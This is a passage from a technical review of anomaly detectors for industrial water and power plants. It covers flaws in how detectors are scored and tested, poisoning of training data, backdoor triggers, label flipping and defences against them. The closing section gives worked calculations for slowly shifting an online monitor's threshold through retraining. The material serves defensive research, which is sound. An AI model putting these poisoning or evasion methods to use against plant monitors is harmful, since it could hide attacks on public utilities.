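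Updating only where the normal errors had clearly shifted raised the average to 0.809. Shi and colleagues chose where to update after looking at each complete recording, so an operator working in real time could not have done quite as well. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series*, had also found that scores that adapt to recent data generally work better than fixed ones.

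Raman and colleagues advise retraining at regular intervals, and automatically whenever new data differs notably from old, although retraining also gives an attacker a chance to insert bad training data. A monitor has to maintain a high standard of accuracy. Ahmed and colleagues believe one for a city's water or power should detect at least 99 percent of anomalies and raise less than one false alarm in six months. A monitor that receives one record per second would process nearly 16 million in that time.

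Public datasets also become outdated. SUTD's *Summary of available datasets* lists SWaT recordings up to March 2026, but Nijsse and colleagues still used the one from December 2015. Reusing that recording makes results easier to compare with earlier research, but it cannot show how a detector would perform on the plant today.

### Data from another plant

A plant that has just installed a monitor may have little data of its own to train it on. The first obstacle to using another plant's data is that the sensors do not match. A network built for SWaT's 51 values cannot take WADI's 123 as input without being rebuilt.

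Even two plants with identical sensors can behave differently. With a net inflow of 1 cubic metre per hour, the level in a straight-sided tank rises 500 mm per hour if the floor area is 2 square metres, but only 250 mm per hour if it is 4 square metres. A detector trained on data from the smaller tank could mistake normal filling in the larger one for a leak.

Relations that hold in one industry may not exist in another. Nijsse and colleagues wrote software that searches normal data for rules linking pumps to flows and flows to tank levels. It found usable rules in the three water datasets, but in HAI, which includes a boiler and a steam turbine, it found no links between actuators and flows and only three weak balances.

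Some knowledge carries over. *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) tested a detector that needs no training and instead compares readings with a digital twin, a software model of the process. The detector gave stable results on HAI, where attacks broke the model's constraints clearly and for a long time. On BATADAL its performance fell, but it still detected a moderate share of the attacks. It raises an alarm only after the evidence persists, so it would suit a slow process better than a fast one.

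Methods for maintaining a monitor may not transfer either. Shi and colleagues tested their rule for when to update a monitor on recordings from a batch process, which makes its product in separate runs. The rule recommended updates for 17 recordings, but results improved for only five. Dehlaghi-Ghadim and colleagues prefer datasets made for each type of system, and Raman and colleagues advise building a detector for a specific plant. Another plant's data may still help engineers choose a type of model, but they should set the thresholds and do the final training with data from the plant being monitored.

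### Simulated data

Simulation is most useful for events that nobody wants to cause in a real plant. Dehlaghi-Ghadim and colleagues simulated a bottle-filling factory and attacked it in four ways, including by injecting false data and replaying old messages. They published the network traffic, process readings and a log of the attacks, so the data can be labeled according to what actually happened. A simulator can also run a backup pump for a month or produce a year of readings overnight.

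But a simulator reproduces only the behaviour that its designers included. In one BATADAL attack, a falsified level reading causes a tank to overflow. Kravchik and Shabtai noticed that the system returns to its regular cycle as soon as the attack ends, although a real tank would need time to drain the extra water. A detector trained or tested on such data would not be exposed to the long, irregular recovery that follows an attack on SWaT. BATADAL's sensors are probably so stable for a similar reason, since Turrin and colleagues suggest that simulated data contains less noise.

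Low noise in simulated data makes a detector look better than it is, because a tight threshold causes few false alarms in the simulator but many in the plant. Raman and colleagues warn that accuracy in a simulation does not necessarily carry over to a working system. Engineers can partly check the simulator's realism in advance by simulating a few ordinary days that the historian has recorded and using the K-S statistic to compare the simulated and recorded data for each sensor. They cannot do this for attacks and rare failures, which were the reason for using a simulator, unless the plant has recorded some of its own.

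## Why test scores can overstate a monitor's reliability

Even a monitor with good training data can perform worse in the plant than in testing. Its test score also depends on how researchers divided the recording, chose the threshold and counted detections.

### Neighbouring seconds in training and test data

Researchers usually hold back part of a recording, often 20 percent, for testing. If they pick that 20 percent at random from a plant that logs once a second, the records just before and after a test record each have an 80 percent chance of being in the training data, so about 96 percent of test records have at least one of the two there. A tank level barely changes in a second, so a classifier that only memorised the training records could copy the nearest label and be right nearly every time. A random split also divides the readings from a single attack between the two sets. For a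 12-minute attack, about 576 of the 720 readings would be in the training data and 144 in the test.

Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022), in *A False Sense of Security?*, point out that this method assumes the monitor will later see the same kind of data it trained on. They accept that assumption for sorting images, but not for security, where attackers keep changing their tactics.

Training on the earlier part of the recording and testing on the later part removes most of the overlap between training and test data. If the monitor reads windows of time, some overlap can remain at the boundary, because two 30-second windows that start one second apart share 29 seconds of readings. Leaving a gap between the two parts at least as long as the window prevents this. Engineers should also take each sensor's minimum and maximum from the training part alone. The score will often fall after these changes,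 partly because the test now includes drift, which will also occur in the plant.

### Attacks withheld from training

Splitting the training and test data by time does not help if both contain the same types of attack. Kus and colleagues tested three published classifiers on recorded traffic from a small gas pipeline system with one pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. Attacks of 35 types in seven categories make up about 22 percent of the recording's 274,628 network packets. The researchers removed one category at a time from the training data and measured how much of that category each classifier still caught.

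A random forest classifier's recall fell from 97.8 to 2.2 percent for commands that changed the controller's parameters. A neural network's recall fell from 90.3 to 6.3 percent for commands that changed the state of the equipment. Precision hardly changed, so checking it alone would not have revealed the problem.

The classifiers caught some unfamiliar attacks. Three of the attack types sent random pressure values. Two of these used values far outside the normal range, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, and the classifiers mostly recognised them without having been trained on them. The third kept mainly to plausible values such as 7.52, and recall dropped sharply for all three classifiers. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would prefer plausible values.

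A second experiment suggests that the remaining recall came from the model recognising attacks similar to those it had trained on, and that it had learned little about how the pipeline normally behaves. When the random forest trained on only one of the two categories of false sensor readings, it caught 55.0 percent of the other. Adding the five remaining categories to its training data raised this only to 55.8 percent.

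The evidence is limited to three classifiers and one simple system. Kus and colleagues wanted to test more, but when they contacted the researchers behind four other publications, they received one reply and no code. They also tried to rebuild those detectors but could not reproduce the published results. The finding also applies mainly to classifiers. An anomaly detector has no attack examples to memorise, although engineers can still fit it to known attacks by using them to choose its threshold.

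### Choosing the threshold or the best run with the test labels

Many studies try every threshold on the test data and report the best result. Garg and colleagues did this to find an upper limit, and note that an operator could not, because it requires the test labels. Their best detector used a separate small autoencoder for each sensor. They scored it by the harmonic mean of the share of attacks detected and the precision of individual flags. On SWaT it scored 0.70 with the best threshold and 0.57 with one that flagged exactly as many readings as there were attack readings, a number no operator would have in advance.

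Setting the threshold without attack labels can produce far worse results. When Shi and colleagues did this, four of their five detectors flagged nearly 80 percent of SWaT's normal test readings. Some recent work still uses this approach despite the risk, including *PhaseNet++* (2026), which sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on separate validation data.

Researchers can also inflate a result by running a detector many times with different random settings and reporting only the best run. Lyu (2026) measured this effect in *Did We Actually Fix It?* using detectors that produce meaningless scores. The main test used 250 series with one anomaly each. The table shows the share of series on which a meaningless detector scored at least 90 percent as high as the best of six real detectors.

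| Measure | One run | Best of 10 runs | Best of 41 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which gives credit for flags near an anomaly | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |

If a monitor's anomaly scores are meaningless, its area under the ROC curve (AUC) averages 0.5. But when a test series contains only one anomaly, the AUC varies widely from run to run, so the best of many runs can look excellent by chance. The area under the precision-recall curve is less prone to this because, for meaningless scores, it stays close to the share of anomalous readings, typically 0.34 percent in these series.

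Lyu recommends using precision-recall measures and disclosing the number of runs. The study did not include SWaT or WADI, and the effect varied among the benchmarks it tested. The effect was almost absent on server data, but on another collection even some precision-recall measures were inflated for at least a quarter of the series.

### Point adjustment

Point adjustment is a scoring rule that credits a detector with a whole attack if it flags any reading in it. The reasoning, as *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) explains, is that an operator who gets one alert can examine the period around it and find the rest. That reasonably describes an operator's work, but the rule has a large effect on the score.

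Suppose a recording has 20 readings, and readings 7 to 14 belong to an attack. A monitor flags reading 10, which is correct, and reading 18, which is a false alarm.

| | Readings 1 to 20 |
|---|---|
| Attack | `00000011111111000000` |
| Flags | `00000000010000000100` |
| Flags after point adjustment | `00000011111111000100` |

The monitor flagged one of the eight attack readings, so its recall is 0.125. Half of its flags are correct, so its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.20. Point adjustment raises recall to 1, precision to 8/9 (0.89) and F1 to 0.94. The adjusted scores would be the same if the monitor had flagged reading 14 instead of reading 10, even though the alarm would have come at the very end of the attack.

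Long attacks make the rule generous even to guesswork. If a program ignores the sensors and flags 1 percent of readings at random, the chance that it misses every reading of a 12-minute attack is 0.99⁷²⁰, or about 0.07 percent. According to *SRLR* (2025), 12.14 percent of the 449,919 readings in SWaT's test data belong to attacks. If all the attacks were that long, the program's adjusted recall would be almost 1, and its adjusted precision would be

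0.1214 / (0.1214 + 0.01 × 0.8786) ≈ 0.93

Its F1 would be about 0.97. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) found nearly the same in practice, with random scores reaching an adjusted F1 of 0.969 on SWaT and 0.965 on WADI. Without the adjustment, their F1 was 0.216 and 0.109, the same as for a detector that flags every reading.

On SWaT, random scores scored higher than Garg and colleagues' best detector with point adjustment (0.917 to 0.869), but much lower without it (0.089 to 0.453). The adjustment does not always have such a large effect. In *SRLR*'s tests on a power-grid control system, it raised the F1 of a weak autoencoder-type detector only from 0.336 to 0.354.

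A stricter version, PA%K, gives credit for the whole attack only if the detector flags at least K percent of the attack's readings. With K at 20, the monitor in the example would get no extra credit, because it flagged only 12.5 percent of them.

*Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) reports the point-adjusted F1 alongside the plain F1 and a PA%K score, while *PhaseNet++* and *PaAno* (2026) have dropped point adjustment. Anyone comparing two published scores therefore needs to check first whether both are point-adjusted.

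### Benchmarks that simple methods can solve

A high score also means little if the test was easy. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) found that popular datasets from Yahoo, NASA and others had wrong labels, too many anomalies, trivially easy problems, and anomalies that tended to come near the end of a recording. In Yahoo's collection, one line of code solved 316 of 367 series (86.1 percent), typically by flagging unusually large jumps between neighbouring values.

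Wu and Keogh tuned the numbers in that line to each series by trial and error, so the 86.1 percent would not carry over to new data. It still shows that success on those series is weak evidence for a complex model. Wu and Keogh did not examine SWaT or WADI, but Garg and colleagues tested a similarly simple baseline, which scored how far the raw readings departed from their recent values and used no model of the plant. On SWaT, the baseline had a composite score of 0.38, compared with 0.15 for OmniAnomaly, a published neural network. The baseline had the advantage of scoring that adapted to recent data, which may explain much of the gap.

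*When Foundation Models are One-Liners* examined five families of models pre-trained on large collections of time series and found that they detected anomalies no better than simple baselines, regardless of model size.

Testing on several datasets would make a lucky result less likely. But Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 609 publications on industrial intrusion detection up to 2021 and found that they used only 1.3 datasets on average. A detector's score can vary greatly between datasets. The detector in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reached an F1 of 0.832 on SWaT but 0.615 on WADI. The paper attributes the lower score partly to three WADI attacks that changed readings by less than the normal noise.

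### When attacks are rare

Attacks are far more common in test data than in a working plant. They make up 12.14 percent of SWaT's test readings and about a fifth of the windows in *PhaseNet++*'s test (546 attack windows and 2,080 normal ones). The higher share of attacks raises precision even if the monitor is no better.

Suppose a monitor flags 80 percent of attack readings and 0.1 percent of normal readings. If p is the share of readings that belong to attacks, its precision is

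precision = 0.8p / [0.8p + 0.001(1 − p)]

The table compares the SWaT test with a year in a plant that logs once a second and is under attack for one hour.

| | SWaT test data | One year with one hour of attack |
|---|---|---|
| All readings | 449,919 | 31,536,000 |
| Attack readings | 54,620 | 3,600 |
| Attack readings flagged | 43,696 | 2,880 |
| Normal readings flagged | 395 | 31,532 |
| Precision | 99% | 8% |
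| F1 | 0.89 | 0.15 |

The monitor distinguishes attacks from normal operation equally well in both columns. But in the second, it flags about 86 normal readings a day, and only one in twelve flagged readings comes from an attack. To raise precision to 50 percent, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.009 percent, or eight false alarms a day, without reducing recall. Most plants will go years without an attack, and during those years every flag will be a false alarm.

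### From flagged readings to alarms

Operators respond to alarms, and one alarm can cover many flagged readings. If the 86 false flags a day are scattered, they could produce 86 alarms. In unbroken runs of 43 seconds, they produce only two alarms a day, or about 730 a year. If the monitor also reports the hour-long attack as a single alarm, only about one alarm in 730 is real, or 0.14 percent, compared with 8 percent of flagged readings. Operators then have much less to check, but each alarm is even less likely to indicate an attack.

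Waiting for several flags in a row before raising an alarm easily suppresses scattered false flags, but runs of false flags are harder to suppress because they often have a real cause, such as a backup pump that was missing from the training data.

Recall also changes when it is computed over attacks instead of individual readings. Garg and colleagues' version of the SWaT test has one fewer attack and about 35,350 fewer readings than the full test. Nearly all the missing readings belong to attacks, so they apparently left out a single attack of almost ten hours. In the full test, that attack would make up about 65 percent of all attack readings. A detector that caught only this attack and missed the other 35 would have a recall of 0.65 over readings but 0.03 over attacks.

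Counting events can also inflate a detector's score. A detector that flags the entire recording catches every attack and, if each unbroken run of flagged readings counts once, raises at most one false alarm. Garg and colleagues' composite score prevents this by counting attacks for recall but individual readings for precision. On the SWaT dataset, a detector that assigns random scores gets only 0.12 on this measure.

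*Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) proposes correcting for chance directly. If a detector scores V, random scores earn R and a perfect detector would get 1, the corrected score is

(V − R) / (1 − R)

For Garg and colleagues' best detector on SWaT, this gives 0.65 with the composite score but −0.58 with point-adjusted F1, on which the detector did worse than chance.

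None of these counts includes the delay before the alarm. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) describes a rule that credits a detection only if it comes within a set number of readings after the anomaly starts. For a plant, the limit should depend on how soon damage would occur. If a tank overflows 12 minutes after an attack begins, an alarm in the eleventh minute is probably too late. Raman and colleagues recommend reporting the delay along with the detection and false-alarm rates. When they attacked the running SWaT plant, a method that adds up prediction errors over time detected attacks in under nine seconds.

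### A test that a plant owner could rely on

A sound test would meet these conditions:

- The test data comes from the owner's plant and from a later period than the training data. It includes start-ups, maintenance and the use of backup equipment.
- Engineers fix the threshold and all other settings before anyone looks at the test labels. They report the first run, or state how many runs they made.
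- Some of the attacks are of types that nobody used to train or tune the monitor, and some keep every reading within its normal range.
- The results list each attack, whether the monitor caught it and after how long, and give the number of false alarms per month. A score alone is not enough, with or without point adjustment.
- The same test includes random scores and a simple alternative, such as fixed limits on each sensor, so that the owner can see what the machine learning adds.

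The test also has to be long enough. Ahmed and colleagues' standard for a city's water or power was less than one false alarm in six months. If false alarms occur independently, a monitor that averages one every six months still has a 5 percent chance of raising none in 18 months. An owner who wants 95 percent confidence that a monitor meets the standard would therefore need about 18 months without a false alarm. The monitor could run alongside the existing alarms during that time, although some of that time would no longer count after any retraining.

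A test must include many attacks to show that a monitor detects them reliably. A monitor that misses 18 percent of attacks still has about a 5 percent chance of catching all 15 in a test the size of WADI's. That calculation assumes that the staged attacks are typical of those the plant will face, but a real attacker can choose the ones the monitor is most likely to miss.

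## Attack data mixed into the training set

If a monitor's training data includes readings from an attack that are marked as normal, the monitor can learn to treat that attack as normal, so an attacker does not have to search for one it misses. Poor record-keeping can put such readings in the data by accident. Researchers call this contamination, or poisoning if it is deliberate.

### How attack records enter a normal archive

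Engineers typically build a normal training set by exporting a long stretch of historian data and removing the periods they know are abnormal. Attacks that nobody labelled stay in, whether or not anyone noticed them. In BATADAL's second training set, for example, some labels are missing and SUTD calls others approximate, so anyone who treated all the unlabelled hours as normal would train a monitor on parts of several attacks.

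Removing labelled attacks from the training set can leave attack readings behind if the recorded times are wrong. In 2019, SUTD corrected the dates in WADI's table of attacks, so anyone who used the earlier table could have removed normal readings and kept readings from an attack.

Ozbek and colleagues also warn about carelessly merged data exports. An engineer might append the recording of a security exercise to a month of ordinary operation and lose the column that marks the attacks. An intruder with access to the historian can also corrupt the training data deliberately, by changing stored values or deleting labels.

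### Eleven detectors on contaminated data

In August 2026, Ozbek and colleagues measured how much such errors matter. They trained eleven detectors on normal SWaT readings and then repeated the training with three kinds of contamination:

- Random injection adds attack readings picked at random and treats them as normal.
- Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack readings closest to the average normal reading.
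- Feature noise adds no readings but changes some of the normal ones by small random amounts.

The contamination amounted to 1, 3, 5 or 10 percent of the clean training set, which for most detectors came from a pool of about 277,000 normal readings. At one reading per second, contamination equal to 1 percent of that pool is about 46 minutes of attack data. The researchers ran every combination with three random seeds and averaged the results. They chose a new threshold for each contaminated model using uncontaminated labelled data, so any loss in performance came from the model itself. A plant that set its threshold using data from the same contaminated archive as its training data would probably do worse.

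| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Attack readings missed when clean | Lowest F1 with contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence autoencoder | Error in rebuilding 30 time steps | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | Sparseness compared with neighbouring readings | 0.88 | 14% | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detector | Spread of the angles to nearby readings | 0.87 | 20% | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one reading | 0.87 | 20% | 0.57 |
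| Nearest neighbour | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.85 | 23% | 0.20 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around the normal data | 0.81 | 29% | 0.75 |
| PCA | Distance from the main patterns of variation | 0.81 | 31% | 0.77 |
| Histogram | Rarity of each sensor's value | 0.77 | 34% | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based detector | Distance from the main clusters | 0.75 | 39% | 0.57 |
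| Isolation forest | How few random splits separate the reading from the rest | 0.73 | 42% | 0.73 |
| Robust covariance | Distance from a centre computed without the extremes | 0.73 | 32% | 0.60 |

Random injection lowered detection scores the most, and much of the drop came with the smallest amount of attack data. With 1 percent of attack readings added, the nearest-neighbour detector's F1 fell from 0.848 to about 0.335, and the sequence autoencoder's from 0.881 to about 0.440. The angle-based detector's F1 fell to about 0.305. At worst, the three detectors that rely on neighbouring readings scored between 0.20 and 0.22, no better than flagging every reading.

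The plain autoencoder declined more gradually and reached its low point at 10 percent. The score for PCA (principal component analysis), which finds the few patterns along which readings usually vary together, fell by at most 0.045, and isolation forest's score did not fall. But isolation forest misses 42 percent of attack readings even with clean training data, so its stability has little value. PCA is a better choice on these figures because its worst score is higher than isolation forest's best. It also trained in 1.5 seconds, compared with 140 for the sequence autoencoder, so a plant could run it beside a more accurate detector with little extra computation and investigate when their results start to differ.

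Similarity-targeted injection was often milder at low doses, but at 10 percent it caused severe losses in the neighbour-based detectors. A reading can be close to the overall average and still look abnormal. If a tank is usually either nearly full or nearly empty, its average level is about half full, and an attack reading near that average may be far from every normal reading.

Feature noise had little effect on any detector, but the noise was small. Its standard deviation was 15 percent of that of each sensor's readings, so for a tank level with a standard deviation of 100 mm, the noise would typically shift a reading by about 15 mm. The test did not cover a faulty sensor or a careful intruder, either of which could push readings in the same direction for hours.

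The large losses call for some caution. The researchers split the data at random for every detector except the sequence autoencoder, so the injected readings could be near-copies of test readings from the same attack. In a plant, this would correspond to an intruder repeating an attack already in the archive, and a detector might still catch a different attack. The researchers split the sequence autoencoder's data by time, but they took its injected readings from the pool made for the other detectors, which apparently includes readings from the autoencoder's test period.

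The training data treated as clean may also have contained the effects of attacks. The 449,919 readings in the pool match the size of SWaT's four-day attack recording alone, so the normal readings may come from the gaps between attacks, when the plant was sometimes still recovering from an attack.

The comparison between detectors is also uneven, because Ozbek and colleagues tried 426 configurations of the autoencoder and 216 of the sequence autoencoder but kept most of the others close to their default settings. They chose the final networks partly by how well those networks withstood similarity-targeted injection. All the results come from one plant, and none of the contamination was optimised to defeat a particular detector.

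### Why a few records matter so much to some detectors

Suppose the training set holds 1,000 normal readings from a sensor, spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55, and the nearest-neighbour detector raises an alarm when the fifth-nearest training reading is more than 0.10 away. For a new reading of 0.90, the fifth-nearest training reading is close to 0.55, about 0.35 away, so the detector raises an alarm.

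Suppose the training set also contains five attack readings (0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92). They make up only 0.5 percent of the data, but they are now the five nearest neighbours of the new reading. The fifth-nearest is 0.02 away, so the detector raises no alarm. The five readings move the mean of the training data only from 0.500 to 0.502. The new reading's distance from the mean therefore shrinks only from 0.400 to 0.398, and a detector that measured this distance would still raise the alarm.

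Using a more distant neighbour only partly solves this. If the detector used the hundredth-nearest reading, five bad records would make no difference, but a 12-minute attack leaves 720. To be safe against that attack, the detector would have to use a neighbour beyond the 720th. It would then raise false alarms during a ten-minute start-up that appears only once in the training data, because that start-up supplies only 600 readings. A detector that accepts rare normal states from a few examples will also accept attacks that left as many records in its training data.

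Isolation forest is less sensitive to contamination partly because it builds each of its 100 trees from only 256 records. At 1 percent contamination, a typical tree contains two or three attack readings, too few to make the region around them look crowded. The small samples probably also contribute to its poor recall.

### Flipped labels

An attacker can poison a classifier's training data by changing only the labels, without adding or altering any readings. Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems*, tested this on a simulated water-chlorination plant. They trained two simple classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine, on 120,000 records, half of them from attacks. They then reversed up to 70 percent of the training labels, in steps of ten percentage points, choosing records either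 at random or by their distance from the classifier's boundary, starting with the farthest, which are the most clear-cut cases.

Targeted flips reduced performance before half the labels were wrong, while random flips did so only later. This makes sense for a balanced dataset. If random flips change 30 percent of the labels in a group of 1,000 similar attack records, 700 still have the right label, and a classifier that follows the majority stays correct. Targeted flips can reverse the majority in one group with far fewer changes. If the group makes up 5 percent of the training data, flipping 3 percent of all labels is enough, provided they are all in that group.

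Targeted flips reduced recall faster than accuracy, so the classifiers missed more attacks, while random flips reduced accuracy faster, which Moradpoor and colleagues attribute to false alarms. The exact counts are less reliable than these trends. The study reports 11,993 missed attacks after random flipping, but that is the number of normal records in its test set, so the two classes may have been mixed up.

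Some classifiers withstand wrong labels better than others. *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of poisoning on three datasets of traffic from internet-connected devices. Label flipping did the most harm, reducing accuracy by up to 40 percent. Logistic regression and neural networks were affected most. Random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, were steadier but still lost accuracy.

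An operator has a fair chance of noticing label flipping on this scale. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, an operator who checks 100 random records will almost certainly find at least one error, and a test on correctly labelled data will show the drop in performance.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is harder to notice because the classifier still works well on ordinary data. The attacker gives a few attack records in the training set a distinctive pattern, called a trigger, and labels them as normal. The classifier learns to treat anything with this pattern as normal. It continues to recognise attacks without the trigger, but the attacker can later add the trigger to a real attack and get past the monitor.

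Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted backdoors in a neural network that sorts network connections into normal traffic and several kinds of attack. The network uses more than 80 measurements of each connection, such as its duration and the gaps between packets. The study, published in October, reports that poisoning as little as 0.001 percent of the training data is enough, or ten records in a million. The success rate at that level varied, however. For brute-force attacks, in which an intruder guesses passwords over and over, the results were:

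| Share of training data poisoned | Attacks with the trigger that passed as normal | The same after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 100% | 1% |

In this attack, the backdoor appeared when 0.001 percent of the training records were poisoned but became reliable only at 0.005 percent, or 50 records in a million. Timing measurements generally made better triggers than packet rates, and combining two measurements could make even weak triggers reliable. When the researchers poisoned two timing measurements together, accuracy on clean data stayed at about 97 percent.

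A spot check or an ordinary test is unlikely to find a backdoor this small. With ten poisoned records in a million, an engineer would have to check about 300,000 random records for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Testing with unfamiliar attacks would not reveal it either, because none of the staged attacks would contain the trigger.

The experiment used a public dataset of general network traffic and one type of classifier, so the exact percentages may not hold for a plant. Industrial traffic is more repetitive, which might make an odd timing pattern easier to spot. But an intruder controls the timing of their own messages, so a timing trigger is realistic wherever a classifier learns from connection data.

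### Removing suspicious records before training

Deleting outliers can remove attack data from the training set, but a simple distance rule can miss records from the same attack because they are often close to one another. In the earlier example, a rule that deletes readings far from their fifth-nearest neighbour would remove all five attack readings, because each has only four others close to it and the fifth-nearest is a distant normal reading. With six attack readings, each would have five close neighbours, and the rule would keep them all. The rule could easily miss a 12-minute attack that holds a level constant.

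Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, look instead at how an autoencoder learns each record. Their method, Bopeto, trains an autoencoder for only ten rounds, while its output is still unstable. After each round it measures the cosine similarity between a record and its reconstruction, a number that reaches 1 when the two have the same proportions. If s₁, s₂, … are the similarities after successive rounds, the record's score is the standard deviation of the changes:

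score = SD(s₂ − s₁, s₃ − s₂, …)

For example, a normal record might go from 0.70 to 0.80, 0.88 and 0.93. The changes are 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05, and their standard deviation is about 0.02. An attack record that goes from 0.40 to 0.70, 0.55 and 0.80 has changes of 0.30, −0.15 and 0.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.20. Bopeto then uses an isolation forest to find records with unusual scores and deletes them. Engineers can train any detector on the remaining records without estimating how much of the data is contaminated.

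Bopeto raised F1 by an average of 11.2 percent across eight detectors and ten datasets. In the best cases it removed all the contamination, and it kept at least 90 percent of the normal records. The datasets include network traffic, card payments, heart recordings and images, but no data from water or power processes. Bopeto had trouble telling attacks from normal records on one of the network-traffic datasets. It also worked poorly when contamination was heavy, because it relies on attacks being rare.

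Masakuna and colleagues acknowledge that Bopeto flags records even in clean data. Deleting these records could be a serious problem for a plant. Ten percent of a week's readings is almost 17 hours of data, and the deleted records are likely to include the rare normal states, such as start-ups, that are hardest to record. It would be safer to have an engineer compare the flagged records with the maintenance log. Checks against physical laws could help with records the log does not explain.

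### Robust statistics

Another approach is to leave the bad records in but use statistics they barely affect. In the example with 1,000 normal readings, adding five attack readings hardly moved the mean but raised the standard deviation from 0.029 to 0.040, because squaring gives distant readings a large weight. The median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median, stayed at about 0.025.

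This matters for PCA, which looks for the patterns with the largest variance. PCA seemed safe in the SWaT tests, where nobody had chosen the injected readings to mislead it. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) had already studied deliberately misleading training data in *Antidote*, using a PCA detector that looked for floods of traffic on Abilene, a US research network. The attacker sent extra traffic along one route during training, so that large swings on that route became part of the normal pattern. A later flood along the same route was less likely to cause an alarm.

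In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010), the detector missed 3.67 percent of floods when trained on clean data. An attacker with a realistic level of knowledge, who could see only the traffic at one entry point, increased the miss rate to 28 percent by raising average traffic on the affected links by 10 percent. With unrealistically full knowledge of the network's traffic, including future traffic, the miss rate was 38 percent.

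The defence, also called ANTIDOTE, replaces variance with a measure based on the median absolute deviation and sets the threshold using a distribution that allows for more large errors. It missed roughly half as many floods as ordinary PCA at any given level of contamination, and performed nearly as well on clean data.

A reduction by half is a real improvement, but it still leaves many missed attacks. Robust statistics work best when the bad records are a small minority far from the rest. Attackers who knew nothing about the existing traffic and added a constant amount of traffic at random times were about as successful against ANTIDOTE as against ordinary PCA. They shifted about half of the training data, and no method can easily tell which half is normal. Nelson also leaves open whether an attack designed specifically for ANTIDOTE would do better. An attacker can also spread the extra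 traffic over several rounds of retraining.

The robust covariance detector ignores extreme readings when it computes its centre, yet its F1 on SWaT fell from 0.73 to 0.60 when the training set contained attack data, while ordinary PCA lost much less. An operator therefore needs to test a robust method with contaminated data from the plant.

### Comparing with a clean model

To find backdoors, Spelter and colleagues train a second network with the same design as the suspect one on a small set of data they trust. They then change one measurement at a time in attack records and look for the smallest change that makes each network classify the records as normal. A measurement is a likely trigger if the change needed is much smaller for the suspect network than for the clean one.

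The comparison is necessary because even a clean network can be very sensitive to some measurements. In one test, the researchers hid the trigger in the rate of returning packets. That measurement ranked 21st when they examined the poisoned network alone, but first after they compared it with the clean network. The method also correctly identified connection duration in another test, but when the trigger was the total gap between returning packets, a different measurement ranked slightly higher. An engineer should therefore examine several of the top-ranked measurements.

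The search may also miss a trigger that combines several measurements, since each one alone might have little effect. It requires some data that is certainly clean, which for a plant could be a short recording made under supervision after engineers have checked the sensors and controllers. This recording might be too short to train the main monitor but long enough for this comparison if it covers the usual operating modes.

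### Pruning a poisoned network

Once engineers identify a trigger, they can remove the matching records and retrain the network. If the original training data is no longer available, they can prune the network instead. They find the neurons whose outputs change most when the trigger is present, switch them off one by one until the backdoor mostly stops working, and then briefly retrain the network on new, clean data.

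Pruning usually reduced the backdoor's success rate for brute-force attacks to between 1 and 3 percent. But at 0.005 percent poisoning, the lowest level at which the backdoor had worked every time, 26 percent of the attacks still got through. Spelter and colleagues do not explain why pruning did so much worse there than at higher levels. An operator who prunes a monitor should therefore test it again with the trigger, and replace it if attacks still pass.

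## Poisoning a monitor through regular retraining

Attack data can also enter the training set a little at a time. Engineers may let a monitor retrain on recent readings to keep it up to date. If it retrains automatically, an attacker who controls a sensor can change the sensor's readings so slowly that none raises an alarm. Each retraining makes the monitor accept slightly larger changes, until it treats the planned attack as normal. The attacker does not need access to the historian or the model, because the plant's own equipment delivers the false readings.

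Discarding every reading that raised an alarm before retraining is an obvious precaution, but it limits only the size of each step.

### Moving an average step by step

The simplest case is a monitor that stores n readings and accepts a new one if it lies within a distance r of their mean. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how fast an attacker can move that mean.

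Suppose the monitor stores 100 tank levels, scaled so that 0 is 500 mm and 1 is 1,100 mm. Their mean is 0.50 and r is 0.10, so the monitor accepts levels from 0.40 to 0.60 (740 to 860 mm). An attacker who wants it to accept a false level of 0.90 (1,040 mm) has to raise the mean to 0.80.

The first false reading is 0.60, the highest that the monitor accepts. If it replaces an average reading of 0.50, the mean rises by 0.10 / 100 = 0.001. The next false reading can then be 0.601, and so on. After i false readings, the mean has moved by D times r, where

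D = i / n

A distance of 0.30 is three times r, so the attacker needs 300 readings. If the monitor instead keeps every reading it has ever accepted, each new one counts for less than the one before, and

D ≤ ln(1 + i / n), so i ≥ n(eᴰ − 1)

For the same distance, that gives 100 × (e³ − 1), or about 1,900 readings. The gap widens quickly for larger attacks:

| Distance the mean must move | False readings needed if the monitor stores 100 | False readings needed if it keeps everything |
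|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 172 |
| 0.30 | 300 | 1,909 |
| 0.50 | 500 | 14,741 |

With one reading per second and an update after each, the move of 0.30 takes five minutes in the first case and 32 minutes in the second.

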